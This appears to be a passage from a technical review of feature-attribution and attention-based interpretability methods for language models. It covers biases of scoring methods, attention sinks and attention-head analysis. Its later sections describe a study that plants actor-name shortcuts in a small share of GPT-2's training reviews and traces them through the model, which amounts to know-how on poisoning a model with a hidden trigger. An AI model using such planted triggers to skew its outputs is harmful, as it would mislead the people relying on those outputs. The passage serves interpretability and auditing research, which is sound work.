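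Some natural heuristics are not tied to particular words, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because they share words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Even a perfectly faithful method could only highlight words that both sentences contain, so its output would look the same whether the model used the heuristic or read the sentences properly. Their combined method can do better because it highlights words in training examples, where some words are shared and others are not. The top word was shared in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version of the method, compared with 17% for a word chosen at random.

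## Tests on random labels and irrelevant text

To measure false alarms, researchers do the opposite of planting a cue. They give a model text in which nothing can predict the label, or in which only one known passage matters for the answer, and check whether the importance scores form a pattern anyway. If a method ranks the first word highest even on such text, the same ranking in an ordinary model is poor evidence of a heuristic.

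### Random sequences with random labels

Kamp and colleagues built three artificial datasets of 20-token sequences. One mixes periods and commas at random, another mixes "table", "the" and periods, and the third shuffles a fixed set of punctuation marks. The labels are random, so neither the tokens nor their order carries any information about them. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models did about as well as guessing on new sequences.

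They then scored 1,000 test sequences per dataset with six methods and recorded which token scored highest in each sequence. The methods were LIME, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, versions of both gradient methods multiplied by the input, and an approximation of Shapley values. If position had no effect on the scores, each of the 20 positions would have the highest score in about 5% of sequences.

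To measure preferences, Kamp and colleagues compare distributions of these top tokens, either over positions (position bias) or over kinds of token (lexical bias). They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}$$

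Their three measures apply this distance to different pairs:

- **Bias-cons** is the average distance between the distributions from two training runs of the same model. A high value means that the preference depends on the random seed.
- **Bias-agg** is the distance between the distribution pooled over all ten runs and an even distribution. It combines any preference of the model with any preference of the scoring method.
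- **Bias-attr** is the average distance between one method's distribution and those of the other five methods on the same model.

The plain gradient had by far the most striking position bias. On the sequences of periods and commas, its Bias-agg was 0.53 for one model and 0.66 for the other. If a method favoured one position and treated the other 19 alike, these values would mean that the favoured position ranked highest in about 60% and 76% of sequences. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first token. For the same model, the top scores from integrated gradients were spread more evenly across positions but fell on periods more often than on commas.

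Differences between seeds were also too large to be noise. Kamp and colleagues simulated sets of ten models with random top tokens, and for every combination of model, method and dataset, the real models differed from one another significantly more than the simulated ones did. A single training run can therefore have its own stable pattern of scores that another run of the same model doesn't share.

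They also report a trade-off, in which the model with more position bias has less lexical bias. With only two models, this could easily be a coincidence, but it shows that a model with low position bias can still have lexical bias. The newer model was not consistently less biased.

It is harder to say how much of the bias comes from the scoring methods. When labels are random, no token helps the model, but its output may still depend more on the first token than on the others. A plain gradient that ranks the first token highest could then be faithful to a model that has learned nothing useful. Kamp and colleagues argue that the other methods should share the preference in that case, but the methods that differed most from the rest tended to have the highest Bias-agg. The scoring method is therefore a likely source of the extreme preferences, though this isn't certain because the methods measure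 different things. For example, a model can be sensitive to small changes in its first token without depending much on whether the token is there.

### The same preferences in natural text

Kamp and colleagues also tested a task that the models could learn. They combined three sentences that each state a cause, or three that do not, and trained the models to tell the two kinds of text apart. Each trio appeared in all six possible orders, so each sentence came first twice, second twice and third twice. If one sentence contains the strongest causal signal, the top-scoring word should therefore fall in each position equally often.

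Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, and the biases were much smaller than on random sequences. In BERT, the top word was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT had almost no position bias on those texts, with a Bias-agg of 0.01 to 0.03. On causal texts it varied by method, from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for the Shapley approximation. (Distances over three sentences are not directly comparable with distances over 20 tokens.)

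LIME mostly selected causal verbs in BERT, such as "increases" and "triggered", while integrated gradients in ModernBERT selected some causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "temperature" and "emissions". Many of the texts are about climate change, so the model may treat climate vocabulary as a sign of causation. But the scores alone can't distinguish this heuristic from a lexical bias of the method.

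A position bias can be even more misleading, because certain words tend to appear in certain positions in ordinary text. Many requests begin "How can I kill", so a method that favours early tokens will give "kill" a high score whether the request is about a process, a weed or a neighbour. The model will then appear to treat "kill" as important regardless of context. Averaging over thousands of such requests makes this pattern look more reliable, because averaging removes random noise but not systematic bias.

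### A fact hidden in irrelevant text

Chat models often receive prompts of thousands of tokens, most of which have no bearing on the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested scoring methods on such prompts by hiding one sentence in a long, unrelated text. The sentence gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin", and the prompt ends by asking for it. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every token of the prompt for its contribution to "Yin". Their measure is the hit ratio:

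$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores of the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question}}{\text{scores of all tokens}}$$

They tested seven existing methods, and all of them gave most of the total score to the irrelevant text. The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Equal scores" is the hit ratio of a method that gives every token the same score, or chance level. AT2 uses deletion experiments to learn how much weight to give each part of the model's attention. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' new method.

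| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

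The misplaced scores followed a pattern, with many falling on common function words such as "the" and "of" and on breaks between sentences and paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' failure to separate a token's prominence in the model's attention from its effect on the answer.

Part of the fall with length, which they describe as a collapse in accuracy, occurs because a longer text has more irrelevant tokens, whose scores add up even if each is tiny. For AT2 on Mistral, the average relevant token scored about 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and about 8.2 times as high at 10,000. So AT2 separated the two kinds of token better in the longer text, even though its hit ratio fell from 20.4% to 5.6%. The gradient norm on Llama 2 got worse by this measure, falling from 1.6 times to 1.2, and gradient times input ended up below chance.

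Another of their experiments suggests that the rankings are more useful than the hit ratios. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long texts and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the rest. With half of the tokens gone, the model answered 79.6% correctly when they used the gradient norm to choose the deletions, compared with 45.5% for the equal-scores baseline. Even a method with a poor hit ratio can evidently find much of the text that doesn't matter. It is therefore safer for an auditor to read the top of a ranking than to add up scores over long passages, for example to claim that 60% of a refusal came from the system prompt.

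The design also assumes that the surrounding text has no influence, but irrelevant text often affects language models. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the accuracy of a small model called nanochat fell from 0.447 to 0.378 when the number of unhelpful documents alongside the right one rose from one to four. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls further the more the distracting text resembles the question. Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by using text on unrelated subjects, such as wearing earplugs on an island, and by keeping only correct answers. The text may still have made "Yin" slightly more or less probable, so the ideal hit ratio is probably somewhat below 100%.

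### A repair that uses attention

ABO stands for attention bias optimization. A transformer computes a raw number for each pair of positions and turns these numbers into attention weights. ABO adds an adjustable bias $\alpha_i$ to the raw numbers for token $i$, the same in every layer, and searches for the biases that minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

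The first term falls as the output $y$ becomes more probable. The second penalises raising the biases of many tokens ($\sigma$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1), so only tokens that make $y$ more probable should keep a high bias. The final biases are the importance scores. Finding them takes 50 to 200 optimization steps for each output, and the results vary somewhat between runs.

The idea came from a prompt that gave three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model usually chose the first. When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the attention to the sentence with "Vin", the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40% and overtook that of "Yin".

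ABO had two to three times the hit ratio of the best existing method in most of the tests. It also did better in the deletion experiment, but only when very little text remained. With 95% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B was right 51.2% of the time with ABO and 36.2% with AT2, while with 50% deleted the two were almost equal. Still, more than half of ABO's total score went to irrelevant text even at 1,000 tokens.

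A high bias in ABO means that more attention to a token would make the output more probable, not that the model relied on that token. If a prompt gives the password twice and the model used only the first mention, extra attention to the second could still raise the probability of "Yin". This difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model overlooked a decisive word.

### Finding the source of an answer

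Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, asked whether the highest-scoring words reveal where an answer came from. They used questions that the model could answer from memory, and added passages that contain a different answer. For the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, their four set-ups look like this:

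| Set-up | Passages in the prompt | Answers in the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One about the club that contradicts the model's memory | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | One about a wrestling company | Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Two about the club that contradict its memory and each other | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | One about the wrestling company and one about the club | Santiago, Ankara |

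The answer "Newport" comes from the model's memory and "Ankara" comes from the passage that mentions it, so the answer shows which source the model used. Sun and colleagues ran five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and compared four methods: removing single words, integrated gradients, attention weights, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight uses the attention weights of the one component that most favours the model's answer over the competing one.

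Integrated gradients and attention weights were nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage. They ranked words from the passage about as high when the answer came from memory as when it came from the passage. In the conflicting set-up, knowing the top five scores from removal reduced the uncertainty about the answer's source by about 20% in a typical case, compared with about 16% for MechLight and about 9% for integrated gradients and attention.

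Some high scores on an apparently unused passage may not be false alarms. A model that answers "Newport" could have processed the passage, detected that it conflicted with the memorized answer, and output the memorized answer anyway, in which case the passage did affect the computation. Tests with two conflicting passages give clearer evidence, because the answer can match only one of them. Integrated gradients and attention usually failed to identify the right passage in those tests as well.

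Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word. Sun and colleagues measured this by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the word's rank, so always ranking it third would give 0.33. In the conflicting set-up, the medians were 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for removal. A method can therefore be fairly good at pointing to a word but bad at revealing whether the model depended on the passage around it. In an audit of heuristics, a gradient method may correctly highlight "bomb" but be a poor guide to whether the model used the rest of the request.

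All four methods became less accurate on longer passages. Passages in the long datasets are more than ten times as long as those in the short ones, and on the longest texts the answer word often fell outside the top ten. Removal was especially unstable. Sun and colleagues suspect that a long passage requires more deletions than are practical to run.

With two long passages, the methods also had position biases. Removal and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, close to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The biases persisted when the researchers swapped the passages, so the content did not cause them. The researchers tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and only questions whose answers have a single source.

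### Measuring faithfulness by removal

Outside such controlled tests, nobody knows which words a model used, so researchers usually estimate faithfulness by removing words. Let $R$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring words, and let $f$ be the probability of the model's original answer. The two standard measures are:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

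If the scores are faithful, removing the top words should lower the probability a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should lower it very little (low sufficiency). The choice of $k$ affects the results, so researchers average over several values. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. Another measure tests for completeness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to be complete, such as integrated gradients, pass it trivially.

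Interactions between words distort both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the earlier model that refuses when a request contains either "build" or "bomb", removing only the top-ranked word from a request with both changes nothing, so comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is zero even though the ranking is right. In the model that needs both words, keeping only one removes the whole refusal score, so a correct ranking gets the worst possible sufficiency. Scores based on removal also have an advantage on comprehensiveness, because it measures almost the same quantity they use to rank words.

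The measures did not detect the biases described above. On the sequences of shuffled punctuation marks, Kamp and colleagues found values close to zero for every method, including the strongly biased plain gradient. They conclude that the measures are unsuitable for models that have not learned their task. Another reason for the near-zero values is that they measured the change in the probability of the "true" label, which was random, so increases and decreases would tend to cancel out in the average even if the model reacted to single tokens.

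The models in Sun and colleagues' experiments could do their task, but the measures still disagreed with the known sources. For Qwen2.5-7B in the conflicting set-up, attention weights had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets tested, although they were among the worst at identifying the source. MechLight, the best method overall at identifying the source, ranked third in comprehensiveness on one dataset and last on the other.

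Because removing whole words leaves unnatural text, newer "soft" versions of these measures use the scores as probabilities. With scores between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and blanks out the embeddings of the rest. It then measures how closely the output distribution matches the original, so here a higher value is better. Soft comprehensiveness blanks out each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the output changes.

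In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this procedure rewards methods for keeping more words. A method that scores every word of a 100-word review 0.5 keeps about 50 words. A method that correctly scores two decisive words 1 and the rest 0 keeps only those two, so it has to reproduce the output from far less text.

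The effect was large on film reviews. With Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while the common gradient methods kept about 18 to 21. Soft sufficiency ranked random scores (0.132) above every established method in the comparison (0.032 to 0.089), including integrated gradients.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

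$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected number of words, and the comparison covers values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models tested, but they still matched or beat several established methods on comprehensiveness. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but blanked-out embeddings are still unnatural input, and Huang and Chan themselves designed the method that did best on corrected comprehensiveness.

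### Controls for an audit

These results call for three controls before an auditor treats a pattern of scores as a sign of a heuristic.

The auditor trains a second copy of the model on the same texts with the labels shuffled, then compares the two models' importance scores on the same inputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers, training the second network until it had memorised over 95% of its random labels. If "kill" still scores high for refusal when refusals were assigned at random, the original score is weak evidence that the model learned to refuse because of "kill". For a large chat model, shuffling the labels only in the last stage of fine-tuning is more realistic than repeating the whole training, but the model keeps anything it learned earlier.

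Moving the suspected word tests whether its high score comes from the word or from its position. If it comes from the word, "kill" should still score high in "A Python process is stuck. How can I kill it?", and a neutral word in its old place should not. If "start" in "How can I start a Python process?" scores as high as "kill" did in the same place, with the same output explained in both cases, the score probably comes from the position. For prompts with several documents, swapping the documents tests for the same effect.

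Results from one feature-importance method should be checked with a second that works differently, for instance removal alongside a gradient method. A preference that appears in only one of them is suspect. For chat models that sample their answers, the check should also allow for ordinary variation. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) compares several answers to the original prompt with one another, and then with answers to a prompt in which a similar token replaces one of the originals. A token counts as important only if replacing it changes the answers more than they already vary.

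Agreement between two methods can't replace the other controls. Removal and integrated gradients work in very different ways, yet both favoured the later of two long passages in Sun and colleagues' tests. Only swapping the passages showed that position was the cause.

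## Attention weights and attention heads as evidence

An attention weight describes one step inside the model, and other steps determine how much that step affects the output. Attention weights still look like importance scores, because each one is a share between 0 and 1 assigned to a position in the text. Recording them requires no gradients or altered inputs.

### How attention works

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information in parallel. A head turns the numbers at every position into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares that position's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$ that it can read from, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

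$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight. The head uses the weights to combine the value vectors $v_j$ (after one more learned transformation), and the model adds the result to the numbers already at position $i$:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Position $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_{i,j} v_j$, which depends on the value vector as well as the weight. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a comma whose value vector has length 0.5, and 0.2 to "process", whose value vector has length 6. The contributions have lengths 0.4 and 1.2, so "process" contributes three times as much with a quarter of the weight.

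*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of value vectors in BERT on 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two passages often had a very large weight, but its value vector tended to be short where its weight was large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. Common words had shorter value vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to their frequency. A heat map of BERT's attention weights would therefore exaggerate the contribution of separators and words such as "the".

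Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector corrects this error but still does not measure the effect on the output, because later layers may use only some of the information in the vector. After the first layer, the numbers at each position also already include information from other words, which is the same problem that Du and colleagues' scores have.

### The dispute of 2019

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with BiLSTMs, an older design that reads a text in both directions and then applies a single layer of attention. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

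Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient and removal scores. On full-length film reviews, their average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with removal scores, where 1 would mean the same order. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradient scores was only about 0.1. Gradient and removal scores usually agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradient scores on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on a position doesn't reflect only the word there.

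For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In a negative review with the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste". An alternative set highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for many texts in all their datasets, and concluded that attention heat maps should not be used to identify which words caused a prediction. The main exception was medical notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights did change the output for these notes, in which a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

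Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but had two objections to the second test. First, a trained part of the network computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Second, such alternatives are easy to find and prove little. If $c_j$ is what position $j$ would contribute with a weight of 1, the classifier's output depends on a single sum:

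$$\sum_j \alpha_j c_j$$

The average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens, so there are 179 attention weights to adjust and only one number to keep the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides one of several possible explanations, and that finding another does not make it false.

They also tested whether attention improved the models' performance, by training versions that gave every position the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that these datasets cannot help settle the question, since changing attention will have little effect on a model that doesn't depend on it. On the diabetes notes, by contrast, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

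In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation, and set how much weight it gave each one. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores with weights from different sources. The "adversary" is a complete model that they trained to imitate the original model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

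| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and the adversary's were much worse on three of the four. This is good evidence that attention weights aren't arbitrary. But it is less helpful for finding heuristics, because weights on any word that predicts the label do well on the test, even if the word is a shortcut.

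The adversary also supports part of the original argument. On full film reviews, one version matched the original model's F1 score with very different weights (a divergence of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69). Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that this is a concern for anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful account of a prediction, but maintained that it can still give a plausible one. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Jain and Wallace asked specifically about faithfulness.

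Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute had skipped the obvious question of why researchers would use attention to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction when they already have methods designed for this, such as gradients and removal. Those methods cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because a gradient adds only one backward pass and a line of code to the forward pass that attention needs.

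Bastings and Filippova also warned against generalising from the dispute, because most of the experiments used text classifiers, which barely need attention. Translation systems perform much worse when all the attention weights are equal. They considered attention's role inside a model worth studying for its own sake, and they acknowledged that the alternatives have faults. For example, removing parts of the input creates unnatural text. Later tests support that caution. Sun and colleagues, for example, found integrated gradients about as uninformative as attention weights for identifying which source an answer came from.

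### Attention sinks

In most transformers that generate text, the first token receives a large share of the attention whatever that token is, and researchers call it an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. Elsewhere they describe 80% as the share of heads with a strong sink. That is a weaker claim, because by their usual definition a head counts if it gives the first token an average weight of only 0.3.

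The large weight on the first token comes from the way attention works, although it looks like context-independent importance. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing the head can use, so the weight has to go to a token where it has little effect. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head gives it a large weight. Otherwise, most of the weight goes to the marker at the start of the text, which has the shortest value vector, so the head adds very little.

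In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that some tasks require attention sinks. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer model with standard attention that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. If the weight fell on ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and the model could not use them to compute the average at the trigger. In models with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some position. The proof does not apply to designs whose attention weights can all be zero, and Ran-Milo constructed one that performs the task without a sink.

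In GPT-2, the first token's position causes the attention sink, rather than the word itself. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured attention from tokens in the second half of 300 texts, each 40 tokens long. In the eight layers they examined, 56% of this attention went to the first position. Erasing the first token's identity preserved 99.7% of the attention to it, but giving it the second token's position encoding preserved only 3%.

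So if a request to GPT-2 begins with "Kill", an auditor can learn almost nothing about the word from a large attention weight on it, because any other word in that position would receive about the same weight. Moving "Kill" to the middle of the request, as in the position check described earlier, would expose the mistake of attributing the weight to the word itself. Similarly, if a heat map shows a refusing model's attention on alarming words, the large weights alone don't show that those words caused the refusal.

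### Learning which heads matter

Averaging the weights over all heads mixes attention to sinks with attention from heads that respond to the content. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show this in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, using a question about a football player's shortest field goal. In Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini, one head gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer. Two others gave high weights to apparently unrelated words, and the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

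Their method, AT2, learns how much each head should count. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{l,h}\, \alpha_{l,h}(i)$$

where $\alpha_{l,h}(i)$ is the average weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ while the model writes its response, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is the learned coefficient of that head. Learning the coefficients takes three steps:

1. Hide a random half of the tokens, on average, and measure how probable the original response still is.
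2. Add up the scores of the tokens that remain.
3. Adjust the coefficients until this sum rises and falls with the measured probability as closely as possible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each, which takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of one backward pass, even when the attention weights had to be recomputed.

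They tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with 400 examples from each of six datasets. They measured how much less probable the response became when they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did better than gradients and average attention on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate LIME-like formula to each example, which needed at least 32 forward passes per example to get similar results. Average attention was particularly poor on Phi-3.5-mini, but that model's attention worked well once each head was weighted by a learned coefficient. Coefficients learned on general examples worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

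The results suggest that attention weights contain information about which words matter, but that removal experiments are needed to extract it. Both tests favour AT2 because they measure the effect of removal, which AT2 is trained to predict. Like other single-token scores, AT2's scores cannot represent interactions between tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' hidden-password test, AT2 gave most of its total score to irrelevant text.

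Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that attention contributes to all possible next tokens, including those the model doesn't choose. This makes refusals harder to explain. If a model is about equally likely to begin with an apology or instructions, its heads may attend to words that support either one. "Kill" and "process" could then both have large weights, and the weights would not show which word favoured the apology.

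### Actor names in film reviews

The coefficients in AT2 describe which heads matter on ordinary text. A heuristic might depend on only a few heads, so it makes sense to look for those heads directly. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens did this by planting a shortcut in film reviews and tracing it through GPT-2.

They shortened each review to two sentences, centered on an actor's name where possible. They then inserted two actors' names into a small share of the 24,862 training reviews, one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. GPT-2 had to answer "A" for a negative review or "B" for a positive one. They repeated the experiment with four arbitrarily chosen pairs of actors, including Morgan Freeman as the positive name and Adam Sandler as the negative one.

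With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy fell sharply whenever a name contradicted the review:

| Test reviews | Original name | Positive actor | Negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A contradicting name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. The paper once gives the shortcut frequency as 0.03%, but the 72 reviews it reports are 0.3% of the training set. The effect varied considerably between the pairs. On negative reviews, the positive actor's name lowered accuracy by 24 points in one model and 51 in another.

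When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that mentioned the positive actor. At 0.1%, two of the four models lost about 15 points of accuracy on such reviews, and the other two hardly changed. Even a name that matched its label only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points at this frequency. These shortcuts are weaker than the invented tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted, so they are closer to what an auditor might find in practice.

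### Tracing the shortcut to a few heads

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that carry the shortcut. Path patching is a form of activation patching that also controls which later parts of the model receive the copied activations. They took 200 positive reviews containing the negative actor's name and made a second version of each, replacing the name with a random one of the same gender and token length. They stored the model's activations on the second version, then reran the first version, replacing one component's output at a time with its stored output. If the model's preference for "negative" weakened, that component was helping to carry the shortcut.

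A few heads in the last two layers, especially one in the final layer, had most of the direct effect. Eshuijs and colleagues call them Label Heads because they directly push the output towards one label. The strongest one attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured the label more strongly. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended mainly on the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each position separately. Probably, early layers add information about the actor at the name's position, and the Label Heads then copy a verdict from there to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer.

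The model decides too early when its heads read a verdict from a word that comes before important parts of the review. In GPT-2, each position can only use the text up to that point. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer begins watching a film "starring Morgan Freeman" and then dozes off. The numbers computed at "Freeman" cannot contain anything about dozing off, so a verdict the heads read from that position can't reflect the rest of the sentence. The final position has access to the whole review, but when the shortcut is strong, the early verdict often outweighs everything else.

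To check the explanation, the researchers copied only the activity along this route from runs with the negative actor into runs with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the negative actor's name was in the text. By their calculation, the route reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The route is an important part of the mechanism, but a substantial share of the effect arises some other way.

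### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the set $H$ of heads whose output at the final position $T$ favours one label over the other by more than a threshold. It then scores each token by what those heads take from it:

$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \alpha_{T,i}^{l,h} \cdot \text{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1} W_{VO}^{l,h}\big), \qquad \text{LD}(z) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

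The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ contains the numbers at position $i$ before layer $l$, and the matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ turns them into the value vector that the head would move. The model uses the vectors $u_A$ and $u_B$ to compute the logits of "A" and "B", so LD measures how strongly a vector favours "A" over "B". HTA multiplies the attention weight by the part of the value vector that matters for the label. A sink with a large weight scores close to zero if its value vector favours neither answer.

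The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews for each model. Each review appeared once with the planted name of the negative actor and once with a random name, and a good method should score the planted name higher. They measured this with AUROC and Cohen's $d$. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two average scores, divided by their typical spread.

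HTA and LIME had about the same AUROC, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA had the higher Cohen's $d$, meaning it left a wider gap between planted and ordinary names, which helps an auditor who must choose a cut-off without knowing the planted names. HTA also needs much less compute, since it takes one forward pass, while LIME used 1,000 or 3,000 altered copies (the paper gives both figures).

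The comparison favours HTA in some respects. The researchers designed HTA after studying this shortcut in the same model. They also compared only the scores of names, so the test does not show whether an auditor who looked at all the words would notice the planted name. The shortcut was also easiest to trace when it was strong. With fewer planted reviews, more components contributed to the shortcut, and the most important head eventually responded the same way to planted and random names.

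On reviews without planted names, HTA placed 29 common sentiment words among its top five words per sentence, the same number as LIME and more than the 16 for integrated gradients. It also gave a high score to the "10" in "4/10", a rating that the other two methods largely missed. The score fell on "10" rather than "4" because the model has the whole rating only when it reaches "10". Such a score marks where the model can draw a conclusion, which may be later than the word that caused it. For example, if a model processes a sentence properly and stores its conclusion at the full stop, HTA may highlight the full stop.

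### Switching the heads off

If the Label Heads carry the shortcut, switching them off should weaken it without harming the rest of the classification. Eshuijs and colleagues tested this on a model where a contradicting name cost an average of 30 points:

| Test reviews | Name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Negative actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
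| Positive | Positive actor | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Positive actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Negative actor | 88.7% | 74.8% |

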